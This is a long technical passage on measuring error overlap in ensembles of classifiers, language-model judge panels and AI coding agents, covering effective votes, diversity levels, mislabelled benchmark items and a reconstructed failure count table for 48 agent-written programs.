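Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures, including the variance, Partridge and Krzanowski's two measures, and the average pairwise correlation. They began with artificial teams in which all the classifiers had similar accuracy and every pair was about equally dependent. For these teams, every measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 in absolute value with the majority vote's gain over the best single classifier.

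The link weakened once some pairs could be more dependent than others. The researchers listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 inputs. The correlation with the vote's accuracy was 0.74 for coincident failure diversity and only about 0.5 for the other measures. One of the 563 has this count table:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n_k | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 |

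The errors are slightly negatively correlated, so the formula gives 3.4 effective votes from three classifiers. But on 13 inputs two of the three fail, so the majority vote is right on only 17, one fewer than each classifier gets right alone.

Kuncheva and Whitaker also tested the measures on real data, using measurements of cells from 569 benign and malignant breast masses. They divided ten measurements among three simple classifiers in every possible way, which produced 14,700 teams. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain from majority voting, and they concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" here. Teams with a larger variance should have gained less, but they tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.35. A likely reason is that less accurate teams have both a larger variance and more room to improve. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that the gains were small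 and that teams of three may be too small a test, but a further experiment with teams of nine gave similarly weak results for most measures.

One exception was the double-fault rate, which is p(2). In one set of neural networks, its correlation with the accuracy of the vote was −0.95. This partly reflects the accuracy of the individual classifiers, because p(2) falls whenever they make fewer mistakes, and more accurate classifiers usually make a more accurate team. Shipp and Kuncheva found that, of ten measures, only the double-fault rate and the variance had a reasonable link to majority voting, and they gave a similar explanation.

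A little algebra shows why most of these measures cannot do better. The variance, generalised diversity and the count-table version of effective votes all depend only on p(1) and p(2). A vote among three versions fails with probability 3p(2) − 2p(3), where p(3) is the chance that all three fail, and p(1) and p(2) leave p(3) open. Suppose three versions each fail on 20 percent of inputs and every pair fails together on 4 percent. Two quite different pools fit this description:

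| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool X | 48% | 48% | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Pool Y | 52% | 36% | 12% | 0 | 12% |

Both pools have a generalised diversity of 0.8 and exactly three effective votes, but Y's vote fails three times as often. If a perfect selector replaced the vote, Y would be the better pool, because it has no inputs on which every classifier fails. We cannot rank the two pools by a single number without specifying the rule that will combine their answers.

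Coincident failure diversity does distinguish them, at 0.92 for X and 0.88 for Y. But it depends only on the average error rate and n_0, so it does not reflect how the coincident failures are distributed among the higher rows.

A good theory of diversity does exist for numerical estimates. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) explains that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the average. If the true value is 10 and three models estimate 8, 10 and 15, their squared errors average 9.67 and their spread is 8.67. The squared error of the combined estimate, 11, is the difference, 1. No equally simple formula applies to majority votes on unordered labels such as "cat", "fox" and "wolf", because these labels have no average. With a count table, no substitute is needed, because the formula for V_m gives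 the average vote's failure rate directly.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

The effective number of votes has become popular for panels of language models. Kohli used it for the nine judges that decided how pairs of sentences were related. They came from seven companies: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge received the same instructions and replied with one word. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The panel was therefore worth

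9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes,

with a 95 percent interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The interval reflects the choice of items but not the choice of judges, so a different panel could easily fall outside it. If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6 votes.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items. That label was right on 290 items and wrong on 29, so a unanimous verdict was wrong about 9 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent if the judges had erred independently. On the other 22 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong, the judges split between the two wrong labels.

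Some items were harder than others, so some correlation between the judges' errors was inevitable. To estimate how much, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation in the shuffled data was only 0.06. This measure of difficulty has the advantage of coming from outside the panel, but three groups are coarse. In a related calculation of lost accuracy, using ten groups instead of three doubled the share that difficulty explained, from 7 to 14 percent. Difficulty probably explains more of the overlap than the shuffle suggests, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

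Kohli repeated the measurement on three more tests of 1,000 items each. One used sentence pairs from another source, one involved choosing the more plausible of two explanations, and one involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, original source | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
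| More plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Picking the best judge by its results on the same items slightly overstates how good it is, but luck cannot explain a lead of 6.5 points. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes on the original test. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

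A panel with a higher effective number of votes is not necessarily more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an effective number of 1.41, and their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. Expanding the panel to eleven models raised the effective number to 3.83 but lowered accuracy to 91.5 percent. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had an effective number of 3.75 but were right 60.3 percent of the time, partly because ties counted as errors. The paper warns against using the effective number to predict accuracy. The number is better suited to correcting the margin of error in a comparison based on many judges' votes.

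### Predicting all-fail inputs from pairs

Estimating the all-fail rate from effective votes is also unreliable. Kohli's judges were wrong on 32.5 percent of items on average. If they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, all of them would be wrong on 0.325^2.18 = 8.6 percent of items, but the observed rate was 5.1 percent.

In other pools the estimate can be far too low. Suppose all the models fail on the same 5 percent of inputs, and each fails independently on 20 percent of the rest. Each model then has an error rate of 24 percent, and the correlation between any two is 0.17. Fifteen such models count as 4.5 independent votes. If 4.5 independent models had the same error rate, they would all fail on 0.16 percent of inputs, but these fifteen all fail on 5 percent.

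Real language models show the same kind of gap. Before the study of 67 models, Chen tested 15 models from nine providers. All 15 failed on 16 of 480 questions from a mix of easier benchmarks (3.3 percent) and on 6 of 200 questions from a harder one (3.0 percent). Because these counts are small, the 95 percent intervals are wide (1.9 to 5.4 percent and 1.1 to 6.4 percent). Predictions based on the average pairwise correlation were 0.11 and 0.50 percent, about 30 and 6 times too low.

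Chen now considers those ratios exaggerated because they came from the wrong kind of correlation. The prediction is a simpler version of the Gaussian copula, so it needs the correlation between the models' hidden scores, called the *tetrachoric* correlation. Chen first used the correlation between the ones and zeros of the failure matrix, which is usually much lower.

The difference is large in the 67-model pool. On 330 competition mathematics questions, the ones and zeros had an average correlation of 0.53, which gave a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16 percent. The average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78, which gave a predicted rate of 2.1 percent. The observed rate was 5.2 percent, which is 32 times the first prediction and about 2.5 times the second (90 percent interval 1.7 to 3.4).

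The prediction was also too low in two other tests. On a harder set of mathematics questions, all 67 models failed on 13 of 298, about eight times as many as the corrected prediction. On programming problems, a smaller pool of 18 models all failed on 5 of 63, about three times as many as predicted. The predictions tend to be too low, but by amounts that vary too much for a single correction factor. Counting the inputs on which every model fails is simpler and more accurate.

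### Four levels of diversity

Sharkey and Sharkey sorted pools into four levels according to which combining rule could work, a more practical approach than an index. Each level corresponds to a simple pattern in the count table.

| Level | Pattern in the count table | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No input defeats more than one version | Majority vote, which is right on every test input |
| 2 | Some failures coincide, but fewer than half the versions fail on any input | Majority vote, which is still right on every test input |
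| 3 | Half or more of the versions fail on some input, but there are no all-fail inputs | A weighted average, or another model that learns how to combine the answers |
| 4 | At least one all-fail input | The same rules may help, but cannot be fully reliable |

Level 1 requires at least three versions and Level 2 at least five, since two failures among three or four versions leave no correct majority. The spread-out pool is at Level 1. Knight and Leveson's programs are at Level 2, because no more than eight of the 27 ever failed together. The first five-version pool, Kohli's judges and Chen's 67 models are all at Level 4.

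Removing versions can move a pool from Level 2 or 3 to a better level by eliminating coincident failures. It cannot help a pool at Level 4, because if every version fails on an input, every smaller group of them fails on it too. Such a pool needs a new version that gets those inputs right.

The levels depend heavily on the size of the test, and adding inputs can only move a given pool down the scale. A random sample of 100 of Knight and Leveson's inputs would have had an 88 percent chance of containing no coincident failures, which would have put their programs at Level 1. The levels also ignore frequency, so a single all-fail input in a million counts as much as one in ten. They are useful for choosing a rule to try, but judging how well the rule will work requires the count table.

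At Level 3, success depends on knowing which version to trust on each input, which can be very hard. Chen trained three *routers*, programs that read a question and choose which model should answer it, and asked a language model to act as a fourth. In the pool of 15 models, the best single model correctly answered about 92 percent of the easier questions, and a perfect router would have reached about 97 percent. The best of the four routers achieved an estimated 9 percent of that possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero. The language model router chose the same model for every question.

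### Choosing versions from test results

When a pool is small, the best way to choose a group is to count each candidate group's wrong votes in the failure matrix. In the first five-version pool, a vote among A, B and C fails only on input 3, while a vote among B, C and E fails on inputs 3, 6 and 8. The first group's error rate is 10 percent and the second's is 30 percent, although their members' average error rates differ by less than seven percentage points.

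Picking the most accurate versions is quicker and sometimes correct. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that this is the best strategy for true-or-false questions if the models' errors are independent, each model is right more than half the time, and the combining rule makes the best use of their answers. The strategy can fail when errors are correlated, because a second strong model may add little to the first. The paper proposes building the group by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this method beat picking the most accurate models with the same number of queries.

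Diversity still does not make up for low accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible triples from the 15 models and compared each triple's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate on the harder test and 2 points less accurate on the easier one, since two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity did help among six models of similar accuracy, where three different models beat three separate answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

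Sharkey and Sharkey's diesel-engine study shows how much careful selection can achieve and how easily it can produce a misleading score. They trained networks to distinguish normal combustion from fuel injection that came too early or too late. They made nine training sets for each of three kinds of input: cylinder pressure, cylinder temperature, and both together. They then trained networks on each set from nine random starting points, which gave 243 networks in all. The best network trained on pressure data was right on 99.4 percent of the 314 test cases.

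Using different training sets reduced the overlap between failures, but sometimes only slightly. Among networks trained on different samples of the pressure data, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. Mixing the kinds of input reduced the overlap more, and the researchers found their three networks with no coincident failures this way.

They built a second group of three networks using only the pressure data. One network received the original readings. Another received readings that had passed through part of a network trained to reproduce its own input, and the third received readings scrambled by a random, untrained network. The three were right on 99.3, 98.1 and 95.7 percent of the test cases. The researchers had tried several such transformations and kept two whose networks shared no failures with each other or with the original. Each group's vote was correct on all 314 cases.

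The researchers chose both groups for their results on those same cases, so the perfect scores confirm that the search succeeded but are not a fair estimate of how often the votes will be right on new cases.

Suppose that 100 unrelated triples each have a true coincident failure rate of 1 percent. The chance that a given triple has no coincident failures in 314 cases is 0.99³¹⁴, or about 4 percent, so around four of the 100 will look perfect. Choosing one of those four gives a measured error rate of zero for a vote that fails on 1 percent of inputs. This is *selection bias*. The triple that scores best in a comparison usually owes part of its score to luck, which does not carry over to new inputs.

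The bias grows with the number of groups compared. Sharkey and Sharkey could have formed more than half a million triples with one network for each kind of input, but they used the correlations to avoid searching them all. A pool of 67 models has about 43 billion possible groups of nine.

Testing on fresh inputs removes the bias, as long as nobody uses those inputs to revise the choice. Sharkey and Sharkey's two groups were both right on all 100 fresh cases, but a test that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to 3 percent. The correlations are stronger evidence that different kinds of input reduce shared failures, because they cover all the combinations of training data, not just the three networks the search selected.

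If there are too few inputs to set some aside, the tester can use *cross-validation*. The tester divides the inputs into, say, five parts, chooses a group using four of them and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The tester must choose a group again each time because the average score estimates how well the method of choosing works. Kohli used cross-validation to test a scheme that set each judge's weight from the correlations between the judges' errors. The scheme raised accuracy from 92.7 to 94.1 percent on the chatbot answers but lowered it from 88.7 to 86.2 percent on the plausible explanations. Kohli attributes the loss to overfitting, meaning that the weights reflected chance features of the items used to set them.

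### When a family of models outvotes a correct one

Pools of current models often contain several versions from the same family, which can give that family too much influence over the vote. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied this with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five were variants of Qwen2.5-VL. The average correlation between models' scores on a set of general questions was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

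Bugaud counted the questions on which the best single model was right but the vote was wrong. They made up 2.5 percent of the general questions, 1.5 percent of questions about text in images and 6.5 percent of questions that required several steps of reasoning. The paper describes the vote's accuracy on these questions as collapsing to zero, but it has to be zero because Bugaud selected only questions the vote got wrong.

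The vote also corrects the best model's mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancel. On the general questions, outvoting the best model when it was right lowered overall accuracy by about 2.0 points, while correcting its mistakes raised it by about 2.2 points.

To reduce the influence of large families, Bugaud had the models in each family vote among themselves, then gave each family a single vote. This raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points on the questions where the best model had been outvoted. Most of the wrong majorities survived, so they must have had support from several families. Giving every family one vote also gave weak families more influence, which caused new mistakes on other questions. Overall accuracy fell from 86.7 to 86.6 percent on the general questions and from 85.9 to 85.3 percent on text in images, and rose from 64.0 to 64.2 percent on the reasoning questions.

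A milder correction worked better. Bugaud reduced the weight of models from large families without giving every family equal weight, and gave more weight to families with a strong member. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three sets. Keeping only the best model from each family cut the pool from 17 models to eight. Accuracy changed little on two of the sets but fell by 0.7 points on text in images.

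Model family is a less reliable guide to shared errors in panels of language models. Kohli found average error correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports more overlap within families than across them on one dataset, and less on another. Among its frontier judges, the error correlation was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. Choosing one model per company is a reasonable start, but only a test on the intended task can show whether the models fail on different inputs.

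## Investigating the inputs that defeat every version

An input can defeat every version for three quite different reasons. Its reference answer may be wrong, it may have more than one reasonable answer, or the versions may share a weakness. Better versions help only with a shared weakness, so it makes sense to rule out the other two explanations first. The investigation has six steps:

1. Pull out the inputs with the highest failure counts.
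2. Check their reference answers.
3. Separate the ambiguous inputs from the clear ones.
4. Group the clear inputs by the features they share, or by the wrong answer that the versions gave.
5. Propose a cause for each group.
6. Test the cause on new inputs of the same kind, and with a version of different origin.

In some pools, no input defeats every version. For Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, an investigation would start with the two inputs that defeated eight programs, then move to inputs that defeated fewer. A random sample of inputs that defeated few programs is also useful for comparison.

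### Photographs that 13 networks got wrong

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) studied images that every network gets wrong. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs each given one of 1,000 labels, such as "hamster" or "spatula". They trained 13 networks and tested them on the same 50,000 photographs. Most of the networks used the same small design, ResNet-18, and differed in a single respect, such as the starting weights or the order of the training images. Others had a different design or only half the training data.

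All 13 networks were right on 48.2 percent of the photographs, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3 percent, or about 7,150. They averaged 69 percent accuracy. If they had failed independently, all 13 would have been right on 0.8 percent of the photographs, and the expected number that all 13 got wrong would have been about 0.01.

Networks this similar could fail together because of their common design, so the researchers repeated the count with 11 very different models. One was trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images, another used only small patches of each image, and a third, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from images paired with text. This count used a looser rule that allowed one model to differ from the rest. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0 percent of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5 percent. The share that all 11 misclassified is therefore at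 most 11.5 percent.

To compare two networks, the researchers used a measure of agreement called κ:

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c),

where o is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and c is the share expected if they failed independently. Identical failures give 1, and chance overlap gives 0. For the 13 networks κ was around 0.7, whether two networks differed in their whole design or only through random variation in the graphics hardware. When the researchers removed the images at both extremes, κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They concluded that the networks had agreed because of the images and that real differences between the networks had been hidden.

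Much of that fall comes from removing the images that all 13 networks get right or all 13 get wrong, because any two networks agree on those images. With an error rate of 31 percent and a κ of 0.7, two networks agree on about 87 percent of all images. The 13 percent on which they disagree are all among the 37.5 percent that remain, and recalculating κ for those remaining images gives about 0.3. A fairer test would be to choose the images with one set of networks and measure agreement with another.

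People can often recognise the difficult images. Nine people looked at 149 pairs of photographs and judged which photograph in each pair would be harder for a network. Every network had classified one of the two correctly and the other incorrectly. People chose correctly 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the least accurate person scored 72 percent.

### Checking the reference answers

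Meding and colleagues judged that wrong labels explained little. A program called cleanlab had flagged about 5,000 photographs as probably mislabelled, and these had only a minor effect on the size of the all-fail group. The split between easy and impossible inputs also appeared in artificial images of random noise, where the correct class depended only on the strength of the noise. The researchers generated those images, so mistakes by human labellers could not have caused the split there.

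Later work found many more wrong labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 photographs and drew a box around each object that stood out. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8 percent of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some mistakes were hard to spot. A search for the origin of one photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

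Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to check images that classifiers get wrong. The stricter the condition for including an image, the larger the share of wrong labels:

| Images included | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 network fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four particular models all fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
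| All 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

The last row contains 1,892 photographs, and the 61 percent is a share of the 1,833 on which the annotators reached a decision. An earlier relabelling by other researchers gave 69 percent. About 21 percent of all mislabelled images are in this group, compared with 1.6 percent of correctly labelled ones. Checking the all-fail inputs is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it misses about four in five of them.

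As Guo added classifiers, the share of wrong labels among the included images rose by a factor of about 1.34 each time the share of images included halved. By that trend, roughly a third of Meding and colleagues' 7,150 all-fail images would have wrong labels. The estimate is rough because their networks were more alike than Guo's. If it is about right, Meding and colleagues underestimated the effect of wrong labels but were correct that most of the all-fail cases had another cause.

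The people who check the answers should form their own opinion before they see the versions' outputs. Checking again with those outputs in view can still help. When GPT-4o disagreed with Volkov and colleagues' annotators on a set of difficult photographs, they accepted or incorporated its answer in about half the cases.

Checking labels with models is cheaper than using people, but the models may make the same mistakes as the versions. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On ImageNet photographs that classifiers had failed on, the pair caught 68 percent of the wrong labels, and 86 percent of the labels they rejected were wrong. In ImageNet-A, a separate set of difficult photographs, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140 images, and the two models caught only one of them.

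Corrections should apply to answers previously scored as right as well as those scored as wrong. Guo rescored the ImageNet photographs in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark. Adding new labels while still accepting the old ones raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Accepting only labels for objects actually in the photograph raised it from 64.3 to 65.3 percent on the images that contained such an object. Most of the apparent improvement disappeared because the classifier had also been getting credit for naming objects that were not there.

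### Tests that reject correct programs

For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests, which can reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks based on real repairs to open-source Python software. Three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. For the audit, at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

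Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of all tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the task description did not mention, so a correct program that used a different name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested, and the other 5.1 percent had other problems.

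These figures cover tasks that one model kept failing, so they do not directly measure the inputs that every model in a pool fails. OpenAI also did not report a similar audit of the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so we cannot tell how much more common flaws were among the failures. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 tasks were broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

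Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. If 34.1 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14 percent of the benchmark. One reason is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. Lenient tests lower the failure count, so an investigation that starts from the highest counts will miss them, but a random sample of low-count inputs can find them.

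### When the answer key explains little

Correcting the answer key makes much less difference in Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of quantities that nobody can look up, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 such questions to 15 open-weight models, most of which answered each question about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2.

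For a typical model, 91 percent of the variance in errors came from its average error on each question, which stayed the same however many times it answered. Combining thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. After the researchers removed the general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, the average errors of two models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

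To look for mistakes in the answer key, they flagged the 29 questions (5.5 percent) on which the models broadly agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of at least 30. Four had answers that someone could check independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. But removing all 29 reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3 percent, from a factor of about 26 to about 22.

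This result is compatible with Guo's. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the median error across questions, and removing 29 of 529 questions changes a median little, however large the errors on those questions. Guo looked at the most extreme 4 percent of images. Wrong answers in the key can therefore account for little of the shared error overall and still make up most of the inputs that every model fails. The flagging rule could also have missed wrong answers in the key on questions where the models disagreed with each other.

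### Setting aside ambiguous inputs

A correct label may be only one of several reasonable answers. A third of the photographs that Volkov and colleagues examined show objects from more than one category. One is labelled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A classifier that answers "desk" fails under the original label, even though the photograph shows a desk.

Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers failed on, 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Wrong labels and ambiguity together account for 87 percent of the images. On 71 percent, at least one classifier had named something that the annotators also found in the photograph. Only 204 images, or 11 percent, showed one clear object, had a correct label and contained nothing that any classifier had named. These are the most promising images to investigate for a shared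 weakness.

For other kinds of input, the tester can ask several people to answer without seeing the key. If they give different answers and can defend them, the input is ambiguous. Such inputs should go into a separate count table, because people will also send ambiguous inputs to the finished system. Alternatively, the tester can accept every defensible answer and recalculate the failure matrix. When Volkov and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose by only 0.05. A correction can therefore change which versions appear to fail together and how often.

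### Grouping the failures

Inputs that receive the same wrong answer from many versions are a good place to start. One of the ten hardest categories for Meding and colleagues' base network was "tiger cat". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports how OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, classified the training photographs in this category:

| OpenCLIP's answer | Share of "tiger cat" photographs |
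|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 57.2% |
| Tiger | 23.8% |
| Tiger cat | 6.9% |
| Something else | 12.1% |

The two common wrong answers have different explanations. "Tiger cat" and "tabby cat" overlap in meaning, so no classifier could separate them reliably. The photographs that OpenCLIP called tigers probably do show tigers that people had mislabeled. A tester who looked only at the low accuracy for "tiger cat" would have treated these as one problem. "Notebook computer" was another of the ten hardest categories, and OpenCLIP split its photographs between "notebook" and "laptop" almost at random. Grouping can expose faults in the categories that someone checking one image at a time might miss.

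When the wrong answers vary, the tester can group inputs by their features instead. Meding and colleagues asked eight people to describe 300 photographs, a third of which every network had misclassified. After removing known label errors and balancing the groups, they compared the descriptions with the networks' average accuracy.

| Description | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has a clear main category | 64% |
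| May have a main category | 44% |
| Has no main category | 37% |
| Shown in a normal way | 61% |
| Shown in a slightly odd way | 55% |
| Shown in a very odd way | 34% |

Odd angles and crowded scenes are plausible causes of failure, though the researchers found no single feature that explained all the difficult images. Testing whether a feature contributes to failure requires comparing the difficult images with ones that the networks got right. For example, finding that half of the all-fail photographs were taken indoors would mean little if half of the easy ones were too.

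### Testing a proposed cause

A pattern found by searching through failures may be a coincidence, so the tester needs to check it on inputs that were not used in the search. Fortuna and Bertalanič proposed that models' estimates are biased towards a middle value of about a million. On the original questions, all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. The same pattern appeared in all 15 models on a separate set of questions from school science competitions. A third set of questions was about the number of objects in a container. The true answers were all below 400, and all 14 models tested overestimated them, as the explanation predicts.

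The pull towards the middle is therefore real, but it explains only about 17 percent of the variation in a typical model's average error from question to question. The tester should report this kind of figure with the evidence for the cause, since a real cause may account for only a small part of the shared failures.

A test should also change only the suspected feature. If crowded scenes make photographs difficult, cropping them to show one object should raise accuracy. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 crops that each contained a single labelled object, but EVA-02's accuracy was 77.8 percent on the crops, compared with 91.4 percent on whole photographs. Crowding may still make photographs harder, because the crops also removed some of the background and tested the models on less prominent objects, either of which could have lowered accuracy.

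Testing versions that were trained differently from the pool can help show whether the pool is weak or the input is hard. Guo took the 5,735 photographs on which at least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed and ran 36 classifiers from two other families on them. Some had learned from images paired with text, and the rest had first trained on much larger image collections. Their accuracy was 22 percent overall and 44 percent on the 444 photographs that two separate relabellings agreed showed only the labelled object. Different training or more data therefore seems to overcome many of the failures on clear images. If the new versions had also failed on nearly all of these clear images, the labels would have been worth checking again.

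The proposed cause should guide the choice of new version. For example, the all-fail photographs may seem to require reading, as when only the writing on a container shows what it holds. Volkov and colleagues identified 284 single-category photographs whose category people could recognise only by reading text. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, was right on 91.5 percent of these, compared with 76.0 percent of single-category photographs in general. EfficientNetV2, a conventional image classifier, did worse on them, at 82.0 percent compared with 88.8 percent. EVA-02 belongs to the same broad group as EfficientNetV2 but did better on them, so the type of training does not fully predict which models can use text.

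### How the all-fail set changes

The set of inputs that every version fails on depends on which versions are in the pool and when they are tested. Adding a version can shrink the set but never enlarge it, whereas replacing one can enlarge it. An update may also fix many mistakes and leave the set the same size, as happened with Amazon's sentiment service. On ImageNet, Meding and colleagues' 13 networks all failed on about 7,150 photographs in 2021, while Guo's 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 in 2026.

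As versions improve, they solve the inputs that were merely difficult, so inputs with a wrong reference answer become a larger share of those that remain. FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, is an example. By October 2025, models had solved 57 percent of its problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated that all the models together would probably stay below 70 percent. Its researcher also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

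Errors in the benchmark may partly explain the apparent limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If a third of the problems have no valid answer to match, even a perfect model will score only about 67 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the second version, which has 338 problems, 43 of them in the hardest tier.

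A new model can also shrink the set because its training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called edit_only that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the option from the software's release notes. When one version succeeds where all the others failed, the tester should therefore check whether the answer was in its training data.

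Problems that nobody has solved avoid some of these difficulties. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68.

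Within a few months, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter of the set, according to Epoch AI. Later models could be trained on the published solutions, so a success on one of the 17 will be weaker evidence of their mathematical ability. As of October 29, the latest known training cutoff among the models Epoch had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared.

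## A worked case: 48 programs written by AI coding agents

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model set up to write, run and correct code by itself. The paper gives a z-value, some averages and a breakdown of correlations. It has no count table, but its totals are detailed enough to work one out.

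### The programs and the test

Five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), running various models, wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from the 1986 specification. Each combination of agent, model and language had one attempt. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the study, notes that agents got no chance to repair programs that failed the acceptance test.

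Of the 69 attempts, 21 failed the acceptance test of 200 inputs. Twelve of those produced no usable program, five crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The test therefore removed few programs with subtle mistakes. Many of the 48 accepted programs later failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

The researchers ran the 48 remaining programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's. As in 1986, a program fails on an input if any of its 241 results is wrong, although Knight and Leveson called the yes-or-no launch decision the "only true output". That decision ignores combinations of conditions that the settings mark as irrelevant, so there could be far fewer wrong launch decisions than failures counted here.

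### Reconstructing the count table

The 48 programs failed an average of 387.44 times each, for a total of 387.44 × 48 = 18,597 failures. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. Within each language, the number was 419, and the majority vote of any three programs failed on at most 419 inputs. This suggests that the same 419 inputs cause coincident failures in all three languages, and that on ten other inputs, programs in different languages fail together.

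The results for triples show how many programs fail on the block. There are 17,296 possible triples, and 11,844 of them never lost a vote, so 5,452 did. If 18 programs fail on the block, the number of triples that contain at least two of them is

C(18, 2) · 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

That leaves 46 triples, which is exactly how many contain one particular pair of the other programs. This pair must be the one that fails on the ten remaining inputs. The average number of failures per triple is then

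(419 × 5,406 + 10 × 46) / 17,296 = 130.99,

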